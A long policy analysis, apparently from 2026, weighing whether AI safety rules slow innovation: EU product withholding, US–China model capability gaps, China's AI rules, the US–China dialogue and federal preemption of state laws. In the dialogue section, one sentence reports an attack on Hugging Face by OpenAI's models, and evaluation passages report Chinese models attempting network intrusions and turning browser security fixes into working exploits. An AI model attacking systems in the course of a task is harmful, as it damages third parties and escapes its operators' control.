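In June 2024, Apple said it wouldn't release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and claimed that having to make its products work with rivals' could force it to weaken users' privacy and security.

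A month later, Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU. It publicly blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported that the real issue was how to train models on Europeans' data under the GDPR. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay using Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts to train its AI.

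| Company | What it withheld or limited | Law behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple Intelligence, from its launch in 2024 until spring 2025 on iPhones | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| Meta | Multimodal Llama models, in 2024 and again in 2025 | The GDPR, according to press reports in 2024 |
| X | Use of Europeans' data to train its AI | GDPR, according to Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Its two newest models, in June 2026 | A US government order, not an EU law |

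None of the 2024 cases involved safety testing of frontier models, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't start until August 2025. Apple's case concerned a different law, so it isn't evidence that the AI Act delays products.

The loss was also smaller than it first appeared. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language anyway. Meta's licence stopped people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with them. European start-ups that wanted to adapt the models were affected most.

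Both companies also had reasons to exaggerate the legal problem. Apple was fighting the Commission over the Digital Markets Act, and Meta was fighting regulators over its use of data. Withholding a free model cost Meta little direct revenue, and the model's absence from Europe helped Meta argue for looser rules. But the legal problem was real, and releasing the products would almost certainly have carried some risk of a fine.

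The motives for withholding releases are harder to separate by 2025. The FII Institute's June 2026 opinion piece *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* says the largest open-source provider held back EU releases in both 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk. By 2025, Meta also objected to the AI Act's Code of Practice, so the Act may have contributed.

Smaller firms report wider delays. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Six in ten of the European firms reported delayed access to frontier models, and nearly 60% of developers reported launch delays because of regulation. The survey found that 50% of European firms actively used AI, compared with nearly 65% of American firms, and ACT said regulation was likely the main reason for the gap.

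ACT's data only weakly support that explanation. ACT combined EU firms with British ones, which the AI Act covers only if they serve the EU market. Small companies also don't usually know why a model arrived late, and can easily assume regulation was the cause. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reported that a third of small European developers had removed or downgraded product features to comply, mostly with rules on data handling and safety checks, while 60% hadn't.

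A US order, not EU rules, caused the most abrupt loss of access to AI in 2026. In June, Washington told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and Europeans lost Fable, which many considered the most capable public model, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. A European government that wants reliable access to AI therefore has to consider American security policy as well as its own rules.

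### How far this carries over to frontier safety rules

The GDPR and frontier safety rules affect very different companies. The owner of an app with 500 users might remove it because updating its privacy policy would cost more than the app earns in a year. A large frontier developer can spread the cost of a rule over all its customers, so the fall in new apps after the GDPR is a poor guide to how such a developer would respond to safety rules.

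The laws also affect businesses differently. The GDPR limits the use of personal data, which app developers need for targeted advertising and AI companies for training. A duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident doesn't change a company's product or revenue. Even mandatory testing would take away a source of income only if the model failed or the tests took a long time.

Small firms could still suffer indirectly. If a safety rule led a developer to release its model in Europe six months late, a start-up in Lyon that builds on the model would get it six months after a competitor in Boston. The EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models could also apply directly to some small firms. In the 2022 survey, 45% of start-ups thought their system was general-purpose, although the EU later adopted a narrower definition that excludes most of them.

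Uncertainty is the GDPR problem most likely to recur under frontier AI regulation. Jia and colleagues explain that investors in 2018 couldn't tell which products complied, because courts hadn't tested the law and the big platforms revealed their own plans only around the day it took effect. A vaguely worded frontier AI law would create the same uncertainty. Clear guidance before the law takes effect would help. American investors gradually returned after the GDPR, which suggests that some of the harm fades as people learn what a law requires.

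The healthcare start-up's 12-month wait came from a shortage of medical device assessors. Frontier developers would face similar delays if a law required outside approval before release and few organisations could grant it. No frontier law in the EU or the American states requires such approval, but the risk should worry supporters of mandatory testing. They could reduce it by funding testers before the requirement takes effect and setting a deadline for each review.

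Apple and Meta show that even very rich companies will withhold a product from Europe when they dislike the legal risk. A safety rule on releases would be most likely to repeat this effect, though the lost European sales would limit how long a company wanted to wait. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, predicted in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) that large American developers would stay in the EU and generally comply. By September 2026 most of them had signed the EU's code, though Meta had not.

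Rules on research itself could have a larger effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that if the EU regulated research and development directly, whether or not a company sold the result, research would probably move out of the EU and weaken the EU's clusters of talent. They were writing before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, and they considered the GDPR evidence on innovation and small firms "weak, inconclusive". Their warning applies best to proposals like California's cap on AI systems that design their successors. None of the studies above can test the effects of such proposals.

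Researchers could now test directly whether the EU's frontier duties delay access to AI models. They could measure how much later each major model became available in the EU than in the United States, and compare the delays before and after August 2025, when the duties started, and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies. They would need to check the stated reason for each delay, because a developer might also hold back a model over data protection, competition law, a missing translation or a US government order. Britain would be a useful third comparison, since it has similar data protection rules but no AI Act.

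## Would binding rules let China overtake the United States?

The European evidence is mostly about start-ups, investment and access to products. American policy has responded more to the worry that safety rules will slow American developers and let Chinese developers build better models.

### The argument at its strongest

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The fuller argument is that if Chinese developers are only months behind, a regulatory delay that would be trivial in another industry could let them take the lead. That lead might matter a great deal, because a country whose AI is first to find software flaws can attack its rivals and repair its own systems before they catch up.

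The country that leads in AI might also set the terms on which others use it. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that China's Communist Party might get ahead and write "the rules of the game" for everyone else. In 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" that the Party would build. Abiri collected both statements for his critique of the race argument.

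Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also make this case. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security within two to three years. He still opposed a pause, because it would give power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On this view, dangerous AI will be developed anyway, and a country can only choose whether to have it first.

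The worry grew in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that the model had "all but erased" the American lead.

ITIF makes a related argument about foreign rules imposed on American firms. It says that US companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, and that China's state-backed competitors "operate under no comparable burden at home". It also cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

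ITIF's complaint is mainly about European competition and privacy law, so it has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety framework. ITIF also expects the contest to depend on which country can sustain investment "over decades". That is a reason to worry about a permanent drain on American companies, but it makes a delay of a few weeks seem less important.

### How far ahead is the United States?

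Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a lower figure of four months for a slightly different comparison. It measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The two comparisons currently give similar answers because the best open models are mostly Chinese. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

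The four-month figure also comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight points by which open models trailed equal about seven months of progress.

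The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, close to the best American model's scores. On a private test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and the American model scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick only the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

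*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It added that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may serve a worse version of the model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber skills. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as American models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

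AISI warned that these results couldn't predict whether open models would match the leap in cyber skill that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open models hadn't matched it by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study that put GLM-5.3, the newest leading open model, six to seven months behind.

| Measurement | Gap | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
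| Epoch AI: Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average | The gap today, or models that developers haven't released |
| Epoch AI: open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | The two countries directly, or performance on private tests |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | Any later Chinese model |
| AISI: open models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Any skill except cyber |
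| Epoch AI: open models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Any skill except cyber |

How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Its developer published results on 35 tests, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Fable 5. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

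The United States still led China in July, at least in cyber skills. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which makes it dangerous to small and poorly defended companies even if better models exist.

American developers also hold back some of their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, as Epoch points out, so the real lead may be longer than any of these figures. The figures don't measure how many chips each country has or how widely its companies and armed forces use AI.

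### What a delay does to the lead

How a rule affects a lead depends on how much it slows research. A rule that slows progress by 2% sets a developer back about 7.3 days a year. A developer with 2,500 technical staff would slow by roughly that much if it moved 50 of them to compliance and its progress fell in proportion.

The table shows how long a lead would survive if the rule slowed American developers permanently and Chinese ones kept going at full speed.

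| Slowdown | Time lost each year | Time to use up a 4-month lead | Time to use up a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week | 17 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 25% | 13 weeks | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

The race argument is therefore weak against a rule that costs 2% and strong against one that costs 25%. For a large developer, the reporting duties in California and New York probably fall at or below the top row, though nobody has measured their effect on research.

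Suppose a law instead made every developer wait 30 days between finishing a model and selling it, about the length of the voluntary federal review. Research would continue at the same speed if researchers could use the finished model and start on the next one during the wait. Each model would reach customers a month late, but the delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next.

The result changes if developers have to stop work on the next model during the hold. A developer that released three models a year would lose 90 days a year, or about 25% of its research time, and a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. A legislature that wants safety testing without losing the lead should therefore care more about what developers may do during a test than about whether the test takes 20 days or 40.

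Even if a hold leaves research alone, the developer loses a month of extra sales, which could have paid for computing, and learns later how customers use the model. Public measurements would also show a smaller American lead, because they count from release dates, although American laboratories would be just as far ahead.

A hold could also slow down rivals that rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This is hard to do before the better model is on sale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor cyber results. A plausible reason is that American companies block their public models from giving advanced help with cyberattacks, so there would be few such answers to copy.

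The race argument is strongest if AI will soon do most of the work of building its successors. A month might then bring as much progress as a year does now. But if this happens three years from now, a rule that slowed American developers by one week a year would have set them back by three weeks. With a seven-month lead, they would still reach that point more than six months before their rivals. A limit on the automated research itself, like the one California's agencies proposed, could shrink the lead much more, because it would apply when each month brought the most progress.

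### What else moves the gap

Safety rules would probably have only a small effect on the AI gap between the United States and China. The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri cites these figures as evidence that resources don't guarantee a lasting lead, since Chinese models kept getting closer to American ones.

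Catching up with a leading AI model takes less computing than developing it first, because the follower already knows what works. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train, although it calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

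American export controls on advanced chips aim to limit China's computing power. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three years of controls failed to create a lasting American lead and pushed China to build cheaper models with its own technology. Abiri agrees and notes that DeepSeek used a restricted Nvidia chip, the H800, for a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1.

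Neither argument shows what would have happened without the controls. Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. Selling China more chips could therefore shorten the US lead by more than a reporting duty would. Washington has already approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200. Officials who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales need to explain why chip sales aren't the bigger risk.

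Theft could matter even more. Intruders stole internal details of OpenAI's work in 2023, though no one has reported that they got a model. Someone who copied the weights of an unreleased model would close the whole gap at once, while a 2% slowdown would take decades to do the same damage. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to secure them. If such a requirement prevents one serious theft, it protects the lead far better than deregulation could.

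The movement of people is harder to control. According to research that Abiri cites, 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories. The US government's order in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's newest models therefore also shut out many of the company's own engineers.

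China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after that order and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. The company can't have trained a model overnight, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and advertising. Still, the order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer a model they could run themselves.

The order also bears on the claim that the leader sets global norms. Customers don't always choose the most capable model. On OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The 61% is probably higher than their share of all AI use, because many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Singapore has also built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

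Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap. In AISI's tests, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. If norms spread through the models people use, the United States could stay ahead on every test and still lose influence, and repealing safety rules would do little to prevent that.

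### China's own rules

The race argument assumes that Chinese developers stay unregulated, which is wrong as a description of Chinese law. China adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the main duties:

- A public AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches.
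- Products must display their registration number.
- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.
- The Cyberspace Administration can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

More than 700 generative models had gone through registration by the end of 2025. China added rules on humanlike AI services in July 2026.

On paper, requiring a model to pass an official assessment before launch is stricter than anything in the three American state laws, which let companies release models without approval. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". The 700 registrations support that conclusion, though they can't show how much faster the industry would have moved without the rules.

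Others think China's rules are lenient in the ways that matter most. The final version of the 2023 generative AI rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. Abiri sees the same pattern in Beijing as in Washington, except that Beijing kept its content controls and loosened only the procedures that might have slowed developers.

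Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different burdens. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public has to satisfy officials that the chatbot respects "core socialist values", which takes time and may make the product worse. But the 2023 rules apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering it. American state laws are also weakest on internal training and use.

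The rules also seem to do little about catastrophic risk. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a network. If the model passed a security assessment, the assessment didn't require it to refuse such requests. Evidence from one model isn't conclusive, and the American models were tested with their safeguards off. But companies normally keep those safeguards on for the public, while Kimi K3 helped with its own still in place.

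China's rules therefore contradict the race argument's claim that only American companies face delay and paperwork. But they don't show that China would match an American rule against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, which a government would want to know before adopting one.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's strongest evidence that China isn't putting the AI race ahead of every other goal is its chip policy. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the available Chinese chips. That makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants to escape dependence on American suppliers than for one that wants the best model this year.

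### Is the race argument wrong, or is there no race?

Abiri and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh dispute different parts of the claim that binding rules would let China overtake the United States. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing, but questions whether deregulation would help a country win. He calls the policy of abandoning safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than careless development takes away.

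On the first point, he relies on how quickly the gap has closed. On a site where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU figure exaggerates the change, because models were approaching the highest achievable score, which makes their scores converge even if their abilities differ.

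Defenders of the race argument can also point out that the US lead has not vanished since, and was still four to eight months in the 2026 measurements. A country that is always seven months ahead never builds an unassailable lead, but it still reaches each new capability first. Abiri's evidence is a good argument against hoping to win once and regulate afterwards, but a weaker one against only wanting to stay ahead.

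Abiri claims that investment "flows toward regulated markets, not away from them", but American-only funding rounds fell after the GDPR, which makes that hard to accept as a general rule. His narrower point, that clear duties can be better for companies than uncertain liability, fits the European evidence better.

He also expects weaker safeguards to produce more cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its rules to keep up with the others, all of them become less safe, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

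But if dangerous capabilities spread within months, as his own evidence suggests, an American safety rule can't keep them from the world for long, because a Chinese developer will soon release a similar model with fewer safeguards. In a study Epoch listed in October 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which a rule on American companies wouldn't have prevented.

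One reply is that a lead of a few months is useful even if it is temporary. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capabilities. That time helps only if American developers control who can use their models during it. The lead is therefore a reason for rules about access and security, as well as an argument against slow rules.

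Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. Abiri cites it when he argues that this idea survives because it is useful to companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple message. There is plenty of evidence that companies find it useful. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese companies, years before people made the same argument about frontier AI rules.

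The story of an AI race can be both useful and true, and Chinese leaders tell it too. President Xi Jinping called in 2018 for China to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen has described AI as a commanding height in competition between major powers. These statements suggest that China wants to lead in the long run, though its reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it isn't rushing towards a single goal.

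Calling the race a fiction is therefore too strong, at least for commercial and military competition. A more useful criticism is that people who invoke the race treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. A government that assumes China will never accept limits has no reason to ask whether it would, and if Beijing assumes the same about Washington, both can be wrong without finding out.

Some people who used the argument have changed their minds. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that leading American laboratories had long said they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't, and that in June 2026 Amodei endorsed binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. They conclude that the argument "has collapsed". That goes too far, because a change of mind in California isn't evidence of what Beijing will do. But Amodei's endorsement does show that someone who still worries about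 China can favour a binding American rule.

### The US–China dialogue

After Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that the next exchange was due by November.

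The announcement doesn't bind any developer. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce an incident-reporting system, not joint rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on anything that would slow it down.

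Earlier international agreements also give little reason for optimism. China signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, but Abiri notes that the declaration's only firm commitment was to meet again. The United States has rejected strict international limits on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and China has warned against any framework that might contain its progress.

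In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was describing a hope, and exchanging methods is a much smaller step than agreeing to use them. But it would be odd for Washington to plan such an exchange if it thought China would never test its models for danger.

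The dialogue therefore weakens the premise that China is an unregulated rival, but doesn't disprove it. A government can no longer say that China refuses to discuss the subject, but it can still say that China has made no verifiable promises. Making a burdensome American rule depend on Chinese reciprocity would require more than a hotline. The American lead is long enough for the United States to go first with a rule that causes a delay of a week a year.

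The incident channel may even require some domestic regulation, because the White House would have to be able to send prompt warnings if it wants to receive them from Beijing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. The United States has no such federal requirement. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, but those reports go to state officials, and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July did not trigger a report under California's law.

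## Do differing state laws put American developers at a disadvantage?

States have written binding frontier safety rules because Congress has written none. Opponents call the result a patchwork that puts American developers at a disadvantage. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI while America's lead is uncertain. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

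The burden that differing state laws place on a company depends on how the laws differ. If only their deadlines or definitions differ, the company can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. It has to change its product from state to state, or leave a state, only when one law forbids what another requires.

Suppose complying with one state's law takes ten staff at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. If 19 other states copied the law and each copy required two more people, the total would be $14.4 million. If the 20 laws were so different that each required its own team of ten, the total would be $60 million, or 12% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. The staffing numbers are illustrative, but they show that the cost of compliance depends on how similar the laws are as well as how many there are.

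Even an expensive patchwork of state laws wouldn't necessarily favour foreign rivals. The state frontier laws regulate access to the state's market, so a Chinese developer that sells to Californians has the same duties as an American developer of the same size. States would struggle to enforce those duties against a foreign company that only publishes a model for anyone to download, but so would the federal government.

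The claim that a patchwork of state laws puts American developers at a disadvantage can support two different policies. Congress could replace the state laws with a national safety rule, or it could ban them without replacing them. Either would end the patchwork, but the ban would also leave frontier developers with no binding American safety rules.

### The attempts to ban state laws

In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, said Senator Cruz's version covered all state and local AI laws and dropped an earlier exemption for criminal laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied enforcement more closely to federal broadband money. The think tank said his new text probably still put the whole $42.5 billion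 broadband programme at risk.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A senator could oppose a ban with no federal rules to replace state laws and still want a national standard, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators liked the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that any new ban would need to come with substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

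President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes his Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't stop states from legislating, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

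The administration put more direct pressure on Utah. In February 2026, the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Fiefia's bill used the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day incident reporting deadline as California's SB 53. It also required child protection plans for popular chatbots, which SB 53 doesn't. Still, if the White House had mainly wanted consistent state laws, it should have objected less to a bill this close to California's than to most others. Its opposition suggests that it objected to binding state rules in general, or at least to other states adopting California's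 approach.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

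### From a ceiling to a floor

Supporters of preemption also began to offer federal rules in exchange. In January 2026, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress for temporary preemption until a lasting national framework was in place. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) says that "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatens national security.

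On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification, and for three years barred state laws that specifically target AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bar had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

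Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the bar. They warned that technology companies would use it in court to get other state measures struck down. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so broad. The White House and some members of Congress were working on a separate package to block state laws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the Obernolte–Trahan draft as unlikely to be the main AI bill of that Congress.

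Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. States would keep their laws on deployers and users, the protection of minors, and state governments' own use of AI.

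The bill would be considerably tougher than the state laws it replaced:

- A large developer would need an independent audit every year. The largest would also need a federally licensed organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.
- The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million a day. A developer that broke one duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.
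- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A company that only wanted lighter duties would be better off under differing state laws, while one that valued a uniform rule might accept the bill. CCIA, the technology trade association that wants one national standard, wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. That is weak evidence that CCIA opposes it, since groups stay silent for many reasons.

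Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, objected that state duties would end immediately even though the federal verification system would take years to build. The bill also had no end date for preemption, unlike the June draft.

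On November 19, Trahan's office published a new summary that replaced the ceiling with a floor, which would override only weaker state laws. The full text isn't out yet. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal safety duties |
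|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws targeting model development | Transparency, incident reports, independent verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent bar in three areas of catastrophic risk | Similar duties, plus yearly audits and emergency orders |
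| FRONTIER Act rewrite, November 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Also covers AI that helps build new models |

A federal floor solves less of the patchwork problem, because developers would still have to follow any stricter state law. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are stricter. For example, a state might allow more time than the federal law to report an incident but impose a larger fine for missing the deadline. Butler argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to add their own.

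### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), he calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, with $561 billion from higher tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts.

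Wagener started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He assumed the gain would build steadily from 2026 and that the government would collect 17.3% of it, which gives $561 billion in tax revenue over the decade.

Penn Wharton had forecast the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener credited preemption with the whole gain, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 without preemption. If state laws would otherwise prevent a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in only about $56 billion in tax revenue.

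Wagener called his estimate conservative because he used the smallest of the four growth forecasts he listed. But the share of the gain that state laws would prevent matters more than the choice of forecast, and he offered no evidence on that share.

The $39 billion also depends on Wagener's assumption that harmonised rules would increase AI use by 20%. Wagener reported that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services contracts. The multiplication is correct only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% already used it, a 20% increase would add only 8% of all workers, and the saving would fall to about $16 billion.

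Six months earlier, the same economist had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That estimate used a different growth forecast and assumed a constant $120 billion of extra output each year, while the later one let the annual gain grow to $659 billion. The total more than doubled because he changed his method, not because he found new evidence about state laws.

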